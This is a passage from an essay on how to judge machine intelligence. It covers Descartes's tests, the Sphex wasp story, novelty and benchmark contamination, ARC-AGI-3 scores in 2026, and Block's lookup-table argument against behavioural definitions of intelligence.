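In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and proposed two tests for telling them apart from us. *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge* reproduces the passage. The first test was language. Descartes thought a machine could utter words but could not arrange them into a suitable reply to whatever was said to it, as even the dullest people can. The second was range of ability. He thought a machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

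Descartes argued that a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that we can use on any occasion. He concluded that no machine could in practice have enough different parts to cope with everything that happens in life.

This is a good argument against a machine that needs a separate part for every situation. Suppose the right thing to do depends on 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the road is wet and whether a child is nearby. The answers can combine in 2²⁰ ways, which is more than a million, and each further question doubles the number.

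But a machine doesn't need a part for every situation. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before, because it applies the same few operations to any digits. A computer can run a new program without any change to its parts. Descartes's argument still has some force, because a computer that can run any program may be unable to find the one it needs. If an engineer has to write a new program whenever circumstances change, the engineer is supplying the flexibility.

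People fail at many things too, so a few failures can't show that a subject lacks reason. If a machine can do a task only in the exact form its makers expected, that is stronger evidence.

### Coping with the unexpected

In the Cogsweb Project's *Flexibility*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman connected flexibility with the variety of goals, objects, problems and plans that a subject can have in mind. His account includes dealing with new situations by combining old resources in new ways. We do this when we understand a sentence we have never heard, recognise a familiar object from an unfamiliar angle or get round an obstacle to a plan.

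Sloman thought that flexibility depends partly on how a subject can represent the world. A thermostat represents a room only as a temperature. It can't distinguish a cold night from an open window, so it can't respond to them differently. A person can think that somebody opened the kitchen window because the toast burned, and that shutting it would be better than turning up the heating. Language lets us add as much detail to such a thought as we need.

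Sloman also valued *graceful degradation*, which means doing somewhat worse when something unexpected happens instead of failing completely. Suppose a booking program accepts dates only as numbers and stops with an error message when a customer types "the Friday after Easter". A human clerk might look at a calendar or ask the customer which Friday she means, taking a little longer than usual but still making the booking. We can judge degrees of flexibility, which a single pass or fail would not show, by comparing how far performance falls as conditions become stranger.

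### The wasp that repeats herself

Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and computers, coined the word "sphexish" for inflexible behaviour that looks intelligent but turns out to be mechanical. He thought it the opposite of what we feel ourselves to be. The word comes from *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasp, and from a story about these wasps that philosophers and cognitive scientists have repeated for decades.

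A female wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again without it. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and that she never pulled it straight in.

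Fabre did see this, but not all such wasps behave this way. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) reports that Fabre tried the same trick on another colony of the same species. After two or three trials, those wasps began dragging the cricket straight into the burrow. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and each day she gave up the routine after at most seven repetitions.

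Dennett took the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Wooldridge, and Hofstadter took it from one of Wooldridge's later books. Wooldridge's source was probably *The Science of Life* (1931), which describes Fabre's forty trials and, in the same paragraph, the Peckhams' more adaptable wasp. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' wasp, and most of those who quoted him never checked.

In the largest study that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving the prey to as many as 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke off the routine and took the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. This suggests that the wasps were neither wholly rigid nor reliably flexible.

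Some of the repetition may also have been useful. Prey can get stuck if a wasp simply pulls it in backwards, and Brockmann thought this was why the wasps kept putting it back in position. The German zoologist Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps go inside to turn round, so they could not skip the visit without learning a new way of turning. One of his wasps tried her usual method six times on a steep slope, but her caterpillar kept slipping down. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, braked it with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

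Even a wasp that never breaks out of the loop may be flexible in other ways. Gerard Baerends found that wasps of another genus looked after several nests at once. They inspected each nest, then brought more or fewer caterpillars depending on how much the larva had grown and how much food was left. So how a wasp responds when its cricket is moved a few inches is a poor basis for judging the whole animal.

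Keijzer suggests that people find the story striking because the experimenter seems to control the wasp completely, so it no longer looks like an agent. This fits Turing's remark that we are seldom tempted to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can predict. People who retell the story are right that repeating an action that achieves nothing counts against a subject's intelligence, but they were wrong about how often wasps do this and about whether the repetition achieves nothing.

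### New to whom?

Having its cricket moved may not be as strange to a wasp as it looks to us. Brockmann lists six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes back out, and on sandy slopes prey often slides away. To judge how well a subject copes with novelty, we need to know what its training, experience and inherited behaviour have already prepared it for.

The best-known case is Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. In 2002 Alex Weir and colleagues reported that she had bent straight pieces of wire into hooks and used them to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Crows don't find wire in the forest, so it looked as if Betty had invented the method. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild New Caledonian crows bend the tools they make from plants.

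In 2016, people learned that crows like Betty naturally bend tools, so bending one was probably not a new idea for her, though the material and the bucket were new. She may still have deserved credit for what Altman calls the transfer of a routine to a new problem. That is a smaller achievement than inventing the routine, and it is harder to distinguish from a habit that happened to work.

Whether a problem is new therefore depends on the subject's history, not on who is judging. The same wire may be new to a crow and familiar to an electrician. If two judges disagree about whether a problem was new to Betty, they disagree about her history, and at least one of them is wrong. A judge's surprise is poor evidence that a problem was new to the subject. People found Betty's hooks astonishing partly because they didn't yet know how wild crows treat their tools.

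We know even less about what is new to a language model, because developers train it on more text than anybody could read. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. A model may have stored the answers to those problems, in which case its success on them tells us little about how it would handle different ones.

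Suppose that a model solves 80 of 100 problems. Here are two ways in which that could have happened:

| Problems seen in training | Solved among those | Solved among the rest | Success on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29 of 30 | 51 of 70 | about 73 per cent |
| 60 | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 per cent |

The total is the same, but the model in the bottom row is much worse at handling anything new. The testers can't tell which row applies unless they know which problems the model has seen. Even then, a model that solves a problem from its training may not be relying only on memory, just as a student who has read a solution may have learned the method as well as the answer.

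A model can also know the format of a test without having seen the particular questions. In the older ARC puzzles, numbers stand for colours. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that testers gave some of these puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think without mentioning the test or explaining the code. In its reasoning, the model still correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is good evidence that its training included a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show that the model knew any of the answers, since knowing the colour code isn't enough to solve the puzzles.

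The designers worry that a developer could prepare a model more thoroughly by having it invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on whatever reasoning worked. After millions of puzzles, a secret one would probably resemble one the model had practised, so the model might have little left to work out.

### Puzzles meant to be new

The ARC tests aim for novelty by making every puzzle different and keeping many of them secret. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, a subject sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an invented example, the first grid contains a large red shape, a medium green one and a small blue one, and the second contains only the large shape, now coloured blue. In the next pair, the largest shape is yellow and the smallest is grey, and the second grid contains only the largest,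 now coloured grey. The rule seems to be "keep the largest shape and give it the colour of the smallest". The subject then has to apply that rule to a new grid.

*ARC Prize 2025* announced that ARC-AGI-3 would use interactive games, the first major change to this format since 2019. The designers avoided resemblances to existing games and required each game to differ from the others in the set. To check this, they asked whether one program could solve two of the games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If each game needs a 1,000-line program, but a single 1,000-line program can solve both, the games are probably too alike.

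Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private, harder, and built largely on different rules. The designers also checked that, except in the easy opening levels, random moves would complete a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

The designers wanted the games to be easy for people, so they had ten members of the public try each one and included a game only if at least two of them completed every level. This is what the designers mean when they say that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. A typical person might not be able to solve even most of them.

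The designers score a player on each level by dividing a human baseline by the player's number of moves, then squaring the result. The baseline is roughly the number of moves made by the middle performer among those who finished. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a player that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets only 25 per cent of the credit. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

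Suppose that the baseline is 20 moves on every level, and a program gets stuck after the third:

| Level | Program's moves | Score for the level | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Not finished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **15** | **2.25** |

The program scores 2.25 ÷ 15, or 15 per cent, even though it finished three of the five levels. A program can therefore have a fair amount of success and still get a low score.

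The designers chose this rule to discourage blind searching. In a preview competition in 2025, the two best entries tried as many moves as they could, hoping to find a winning combination. A flexible subject should explore an unfamiliar game, and the rule allows for this. The people who set the baseline had to explore too, so a program loses marks only for exploring more wastefully than they did.

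### From half a per cent to almost all

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 0.37 per cent. After the ARC Prize Foundation revised the scoring in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was first with 0.50. The best scores then rose quickly:

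| Date (2026) | Model | Set-up | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's own | 99.9 |

The July figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and both September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The September scores differ because the two set-ups retain different information. The standard set-up keeps only what the model writes in its notes. The provider's set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, which the testers can't see, and condenses long records so that the model can keep using them.

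OpenAI had complained about this before Astra appeared. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in the standard set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and its records were condensed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives its overall score with these settings as 38.3 per cent. That is nearly five times 7.8, not the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

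Memory made a bigger difference to Astra's score than extra reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the provider's set-up with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard set-up with reasoning at the maximum. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, since they come from different set-ups. In the same set-up, Sol scored 7.8 and Astra 62.7.

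Chollet, who helped to design the test, objects to software that is made specially for it or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a provider offers to all users, if the testers report them. This distinction seems reasonable, because remembering one's earlier reasoning gives no hint about how a game works, and the people who tried the games could remember theirs. In the standard set-up, a model is more like the retired doctor with her notebook, who may be able to solve a problem but has to write down everything she will need. So 62.7 per cent is a fair result for comparing models, but a doubtful measure of Astra's flexibility when it can remember its reasoning.

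With the provider's set-up and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games they could solve.

The test counts a player's moves but not the other resources it uses, such as the money spent on Astra's thinking. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817. If that covered all 55 games in the set used for testing such models, it comes to about $340 a game. The human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved. We can infer little about intelligence from the price.

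Later scores have been higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent, again with the provider's set-up. In a separate competition for programs that can run offline, the winning team scored 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

### Flexible or well prepared?

Astra had not seen the private games, as far as anyone knows, but its developers knew what kind of games they would be. The same is true of Opus 5. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed it after the format became public and could have trained it to explore, plan and recover from mistakes in similar puzzles. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained it on the actual games.

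Results on another test suggest that preparation did help. Guanghan Ning has a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness. Opus 5's improvement over an earlier model, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is what we would expect if Anthropic had trained the model on puzzles of the same general kind, though his test can't show what the training data contained.

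Knowing the rules before the first move is impressive in a way, but it is hardly a response to something new, any more than recognising a chess opening is. The weaker result on the unusual game is more worrying, because Sloman understood flexibility as the ability to combine old resources in new ways. However, one game is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, since a model can do badly on a particular game for many reasons.

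In an earlier experiment, preparation raised a model's score without making it flexible. Researchers at Duke University used a few public games to develop software that helps models play ARC-AGI-3. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent with the software and zero without it. On another game, it scored zero either way. The researchers' strategy evidently suited only some games, and Opus 4.6 couldn't adapt it to the others.

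Astra's results are harder to explain this way, because it succeeded on almost all the games. ARC Prize also reports that it invented a compact notation for each game, recording where things were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In another set-up, which let it write and run programs, Astra played *tu93*, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. It also wrote one to check whether its predictions matched what it saw. These programs helped it play, so the result depended on both the model and its tools. But Astra wrote the programs for that game, and it revised its picture of the game as new obstacles appeared.

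Training and flexibility can go together. A pianist who has practised sight-reading for years can play a piece she has never seen. Similarly, a model may have learned from thousands of practice games to test each control before making a plan. If that habit also helps it with unfamiliar software or a badly written instruction manual, it is a general skill and we should count it towards the model's intelligence, but we should give the model much less credit if the habit helps only with coloured squares on a grid.

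The human testers also had some preparation. The games contain no letters or traffic lights, but anybody who has played a video game knows that levels get harder and that it helps to find out what each button does. *ARC-AGI-3* overstates the case when it claims that human reasoning, unlike a model's, "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". People can reason about some things they have never studied, but few could diagnose a rare disease without knowing any medicine, however well they reasoned.

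Testers need to change the format as well as the puzzles to separate flexibility from preparation for a format. ARC-AGI-3 did this in March by replacing grids with games, and the best scores fell below 1 per cent. By September the format was six months old, so a high score was weaker evidence of flexibility than it would have been at the start. In a statement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt, the ARC Prize Foundation's president, still credited Astra with a step change in solving new environments and in learning to solve them efficiently. His foundation adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent how complex and open-ended the real world is.

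Unsolved problems in mathematics are new in a different way, because nobody knows the answers. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI based a test on 68 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A developer can't train a model on a solution that doesn't exist, so the model couldn't produce a correct proof from memory alone unless somebody had already published one without the testers noticing.

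But a problem that nobody has solved can be more familiar to some solvers than to others. A model that has read most published mathematics may know several methods that nearly work, and need only one further step. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, yet the same model scored 7.8 per cent on games that members of the public could solve in minutes. OpenAI blamed the set-up for that low score, and its later result suggests that it was at least partly right. The contrast also fits the idea that training had prepared the model far better for mathematics than for the games. Even if that is so, the proof would be no less of an achievement, because human mathematicians usually prepare for decades before they prove something important, and we don't think less of their proofs for it.

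## Whether performance is enough

A proof copied from someone else is still valid, but we would stop admiring its supposed author once we learned it was copied. This suggests that performing well is evidence of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. Yet if a subject can handle every task we give it, asking whether it is really intelligent can seem perverse.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the disagreement by comparing illness with fluency. A healthy boy can fake being ill to stay at home, because illness is a hidden cause of symptoms and he can produce the symptoms without it. But nobody can fake fluency in Italian by speaking perfect Italian for an hour, because fluency is just the ability to speak that way. People who think performance is enough think intelligence is like fluency, while their opponents think it is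 more like an illness.

### The definition Block attacks

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best-known argument that performance is not enough. Block defends *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it. On this view, two subjects could behave alike in every possible situation, and yet only one of them be intelligent. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being brighter than somebody else. Ryle held the opposite view, because he thought we judge people's capacities and skills, not the causes behind them.

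Block first builds the best behavioural definition he can, repairing each version in turn:

1. *A subject is intelligent if it passes the Turing test*, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person. This makes the test infallible, though a subject might pass by luck or fail for some irrelevant reason.
2. *It is intelligent if it is disposed to pass.* This allows for luck but still relies on the judge, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or be too easily fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.
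3. *It is intelligent if it is disposed to reply sensibly, whatever anyone says to it.* This removes the judge, but it excludes an intelligent prisoner who pretends to be stupid.
4. *It is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly, whatever anyone says to it.* The prisoner has this capacity even while he hides it.

Block lets his opponents assume that someone can define "sensible". The fourth version then looks strong, because it is hard to see how a subject with no intelligence could fake it perfectly.

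### The machine with a list

Block then describes a machine that he thinks does that. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which the second speaker always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. It continues this way until the hour is up.

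The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent by the fourth definition. But it only searches a list. Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and concludes that the definition is wrong. He also thinks that a list could control a robot, provided that the robot's senses can register only a finite number of different things, as a digital camera does. Such a robot could open every latch that the toddler and the crow can, just by looking up what to do.

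Ryle could dismiss a clock because it does only one thing, but that reason doesn't apply to Block's machine, whose list would contain a suitable reply to any variation he tried.

Block rules out one kind of process without requiring any other, including our own. He imagines that we trade with Martians for years and enjoy their films, then discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. He says it would be crude prejudice to decide that they had never been intelligent.

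### How long the list would be

Suppose a conversation lasts only 200 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000²⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁰⁰, possible sequences of words. By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

We could shorten the list in three ways. Block suggests holding the test in Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words. We could also leave out gibberish. Shieber estimates that an English word carries about five bits of information, so predicting it is about as hard as guessing which of 2⁵, or 32, equally likely words will come next. The programmers could also store one reply to each thing the judge might say, instead of every sensible reply, so that the list would grow only with the judge's half of the conversation.

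| What the list has to cover | Number of sequences |
|---|---|
| 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁸⁰⁰ |
| 200 words of Basic English | about 10⁵⁸⁶ |
| 200 words of ordinary English, with 32 choices for each word | about 10³⁰¹ |
| The judge's 100 words only, with 32 choices for each word | about 10¹⁵⁰ |

Even if every atom could store a whole reply, the shortest of these lists would fill about 10⁷⁰ universes.

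Shieber uses this kind of calculation to defend the Turing test. He takes a generous estimate of how much information the universe can hold and rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. A machine that used all of it would have replies ready for a conversation of about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to speak. If the true limit were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the machine would still run out of replies after about 800 words.

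A machine the size of the universe would also be too slow, because signals from its distant parts would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014) accounts for this delay in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* and reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, the limit would be less than six seconds.

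A judge can't try every possible conversation, but Shieber points out that a random sample is enough. If a machine had answers to only half of all possible questions, its chance of answering 20 randomly chosen ones would be about one in a million. So if a subject talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge likes, we can be practically certain that it isn't just looking up its replies.

This depends on the judge's questions being hard to predict. Real people often ask the same things, and a program could handle many of them with a modest list of likely questions and a few of Weizenbaum's tricks. Block suggests a hybrid of this kind. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that a few tricks would barely shorten the list. To work without the list, a program would need ways of representing knowledge and following a topic, and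 would no longer be trivial. This reply is convincing for an hour-long test with a determined judge, but less so for a short chat. Shieber himself warns that a demonstration proves little if the questioner keeps to subjects the program handles well. Benchmarks whose questions have leaked into a model's training data have the same weakness.

### Whether an impossible machine matters

Block expected people to object that his machine could not exist. He answers that it only has to be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Similarly, passing a jeweller's tests can't be what makes something gold, because we understand what a perfect fake would be, even if no forger could make one.

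Block adds that the machine might be physically possible after all, because if matter were infinitely divisible, the list could fit in a space the size of a head. Shieber replies that, according to modern physics, any region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides.

Others say that an account of intelligence need not cover impossible cases. McDermott says that Proudfoot and the philosopher Jack Copeland take Turing to have claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his test thinks. A machine that can't exist is not a counterexample to that claim.

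Block answers that if the capacity to reply sensibly always goes with intelligence, there should be a reason. Perhaps only a mind organised in a certain way can produce such replies. In that case, he says, we should identify intelligence with the organisation, not the capacity.

Block's argument is a strong point about what intelligence is, but it doesn't affect the claim that the test is a good way to detect it. Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle and claims only that a real test would expose the machine. If it would, the possibility of such a machine is no practical reason to distrust the test.

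We may also doubt our verdict on the machine. People learned to use the word "intelligent" by judging one another and animals, none of whom relied on a list too big to fit in the universe. The word's ordinary meaning may not settle whether a machine that does is intelligent.

Dennett, who commented on an early version of Block's paper, proposed changing the definition so that a subject counts as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block replies that this concedes his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the subject. He is right, but Shieber's calculation shows that a judge can check a closely related condition from outside, since nothing that relied on an exponentially growing list could keep talking for long.

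### Whose intelligence it is

Block says that all the intelligence his machine shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. A critic could argue that the replies are therefore the programmers' own performance, delivered later. In that case, the behaviour does have an intelligent subject, the programmers, and Block hasn't described intelligent behaviour without one.

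Block gives two reasons to resist this. He contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which passes the questions on to somebody who thinks of the answers. The machine's programmers never hear the questions, so the machine itself responds. He also says that the machine is unintelligent because so little goes on inside it, and that it would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about by a cosmic accident, without any programmers.

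He also does not think that every machine's intelligence belongs to its makers. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even if the parents did a lot to develop it.

McDermott imagines a list with a different origin. An automatic procedure starts with a program that models a human mind and rewrites it step by step until it looks up its replies instead of computing them. McDermott argues that if we were willing to call the original program intelligent, we can't dismiss the possibility that the rewritten one is intelligent too.

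But we know only that the two programs would give the same replies. If a pupil solves every problem in a textbook and writes down the answers, the answer sheet still doesn't understand algebra. McDermott could say that a list with an answer to every possible question is different, but he would need to explain why completeness matters.

### Memorised, lucky and copied answers

Block also claims support from ordinary practice. In his example, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, and we think he is a genius. Then we learn that he has been copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, a trick he found in a comic book. Block says that by our ordinary concept of intelligence, a performance is misleading to the extent that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. We also withdraw praise when we learn that a pupil memorised or guessed an answer, as we would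 expect from Altman's contrasts between intelligence and habit or chance.

A simpler explanation may be that we now expect less of these people. Jones would probably lose to a single grandmaster, and the pupil would be stuck if the teacher changed the numbers. Someone who thought only performance mattered would also withdraw the praise, because Jones and the pupil turned out to lack the capacity.

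To test this explanation, we need a case where we withdraw praise without expecting worse performance in the future. Suppose Ella copied an answer in March but had mastered the subject by June. We would have no doubts about her future performance, but we would still give her no credit for the March answer. So we are not just predicting how well she will do. We may, however, be judging how she would have done in March if the teacher had asked a slightly different question.

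Now suppose that Jones has an earpiece, and that a grandmaster will whisper moves to him for the rest of his life. Jones will play superbly against anyone, in any position. We would still say that the grandmaster is the good player, and our reason can't be that we doubt Jones will keep playing well. To know whose skill we are seeing, we have to know how the moves are produced, which in this case means knowing about the earpiece.

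Ordinary practice therefore supports part of Block's conclusion. Even if we know everything Jones will do and would do, we don't know whether the intelligence is his. Ordinary practice gives less support to Block's verdict on a machine whose list arose by accident, because nobody else can be credited with the intelligence, and people have never had to judge anything like it.

### Looking inside language models

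If Shieber is right about the physics, no language model can be Block's machine. But a model could recall some answers and work out others, and it is hard to tell from outside which it is doing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how these models work, explains that they can memorise text word for word and can also piece a memory together from several similar passages. The survey reports that memorisation has its strongest effect on factual questions.

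Some researchers therefore trace what happens inside a model. They treat it as a network of parts joined by links, and look for a *circuit*, a small set of links that can produce a particular behaviour almost as well as the whole model does.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) uses this method to compare memorising with reasoning. The researchers studied models that had learned wrong answers to some of their training problems. For example, a model might learn to add from thousands of correct sums and a few false ones, such as 23 + 45 = 71. If it then answers 71, it has presumably memorised that answer, since ordinary addition gives 68. The researchers estimated how much each link contributed when a model gave memorised wrong answers and when it solved problems outside its training set.

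The circuit for solving problems appeared to be part of the circuit for giving memorised answers. So even when the models had memorised a different answer, they seemed to go through the general procedure first and then do something extra to give the memorised one. Block's machine differs from these models because it has no general procedure.

This evidence is limited because links shared by two circuits may function differently in each. The method also depends on wrong answers, which make the case unusual. A model that has memorised a *correct* answer might be less likely to work anything out.

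*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) studies models that recite their training text. On a task about whether to begin reciting, the circuit had 141 links, 0.43 per cent of the model's total. On another task, 14 links worked about as well. The researchers found it easier to stop a model reciting a memorised passage than to make it treat another passage as memorised. They doubt that such small circuits are the whole mechanism, and suggest they may have found what triggers the recitation rather than where the model stores the text.

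Another approach is to look for an overall difference between reasoning and recall. According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single pattern in a model's internal activity controls the balance between the two. The pattern can separate questions that call for reasoning from those that call for remembered facts. But a model may have seen the solution to a reasoning problem in training, so the type of question doesn't tell us how the model reached its answer.

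Better versions of these methods might one day show what a model recalled and what it worked out in each answer. We would then know which answers deserve credit, but we might still disagree about whether the model is intelligent. People recall a lot too, and we don't think less of a mathematician for knowing her times tables by heart. Block says that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing. He thinks this may have something to do with applying abstract principles, but admits that he can't say much more. Without a fuller account, we couldn't tell whether a model's processing was rich enough, even if we had a complete map of its circuits.

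## What this means for defining machine intelligence

Researchers have spent seventy years trying to build intelligent machines without agreeing on what intelligence is. The pioneers avoided the problem by using the standard people already apply to one another.

### Definitions that borrow the human standard

American computer scientists including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, when they proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, according to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026). They described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that we would call intelligent in a human being. In 1968, Minsky defined AI in terms of tasks, as the science of getting machines to do whatever "would require intelligence if done by people", according to *On the Measure of a Model* (2025).

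The Dartmouth definition depends on which human being we have in mind. We would call a two-year-old intelligent for lifting a latch, but not an adult.

Minsky's definition has a different flaw, which is that a machine doesn't necessarily have any intelligence just because it does something people need intelligence to do. To work out 347 × 86 on paper, a child multiplies 347 by 6 and by 80, then adds the results to get 29,842. She needs some intelligence to follow her teacher's explanation, keep the columns straight and notice when an answer looks far too big. A pocket calculator gets the same answer by a fixed series of operations on ones and zeros. Similarly, a robot can cross a minefield without the courage a person would need.

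The Dartmouth definition can lead us to make the same mistake. When we call someone intelligent for multiplying large numbers in her head, we assume that she has no hidden calculator and learned arithmetic in the usual way. If we then call a machine intelligent because it gives the same answers, we are drawing the same conclusion without the assumptions that supported it.

McCarthy and Minsky were describing a field of research. Minsky's definition is useful for that because it helps engineers decide what to attempt, and chess programs and calculators fit it well. But it doesn't work as a test of whether the finished machine is intelligent. It also can't be applied to tasks that nobody could do, such as comparing a million X-rays in a minute, because we can't say what such a task would require of a person.

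### Taking the word back

People often stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck noticed that this kept happening in AI research. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls this the *AI effect* and contrasts it with the *ELIZA effect*, the tendency to imagine intelligence in a program because it sounds human. ELIZA was the imitation psychiatrist that Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to in private. On the paper's reading, Turing knew about both tendencies and chose average people as interrogators partly because he expected experts to explain away a machine's intelligence.

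One explanation of the AI effect is that people change the standard for intelligence because they don't want a machine to meet it. Another is that they learn from the machine's success that the task was a poor sign of intelligence.

Suppose a judge in the 1980s thinks one chess computer in ten is intelligent. She expects an intelligent one to have a 90 per cent chance of becoming good enough to beat the world champion, and an unintelligent one to have a 5 per cent chance. Among 1,000 computers, 90 of the 100 intelligent ones and 45 of the 900 unintelligent ones would succeed. If she hears that a computer has won, she should put the probability that it is intelligent at 90 in 135, or two in three.

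She then learns that the winner searches enormous numbers of positions by a fixed procedure. She realises that an unintelligent computer could do this just as well, so she raises her estimate of the share of unintelligent computers that would succeed from 5 per cent to 90. Now 810 of them would succeed too, and the probability that the winner is intelligent falls to 90 in 900, the same one in ten she started with. She still means the same thing by "intelligent", and can still treat skill at chess as a good sign of intelligence in people, because they can't search like that.

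But if her only reason for raising the figure is that a machine has won, she is assuming that no machine could be intelligent. We can tell the difference by asking judges to name a sign of intelligence before any machine succeeds, and to explain afterwards why they no longer accept it. For chess, they could point to the machine's search procedure.

People may also have withdrawn less than they seem to have. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) say we have not considered long series of rote sums central to human intelligence. They think chatbots are different because chatbots seem to share abilities we had considered distinctly human.

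### The case for current language models

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. The four are academics at the University of California San Diego, and their fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science.

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They explain this as a matter of *breadth*, meaning abilities in many areas, and *depth*, meaning strong performance in each. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they think that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can recognise clear cases without one. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't. In outline, the argument is:

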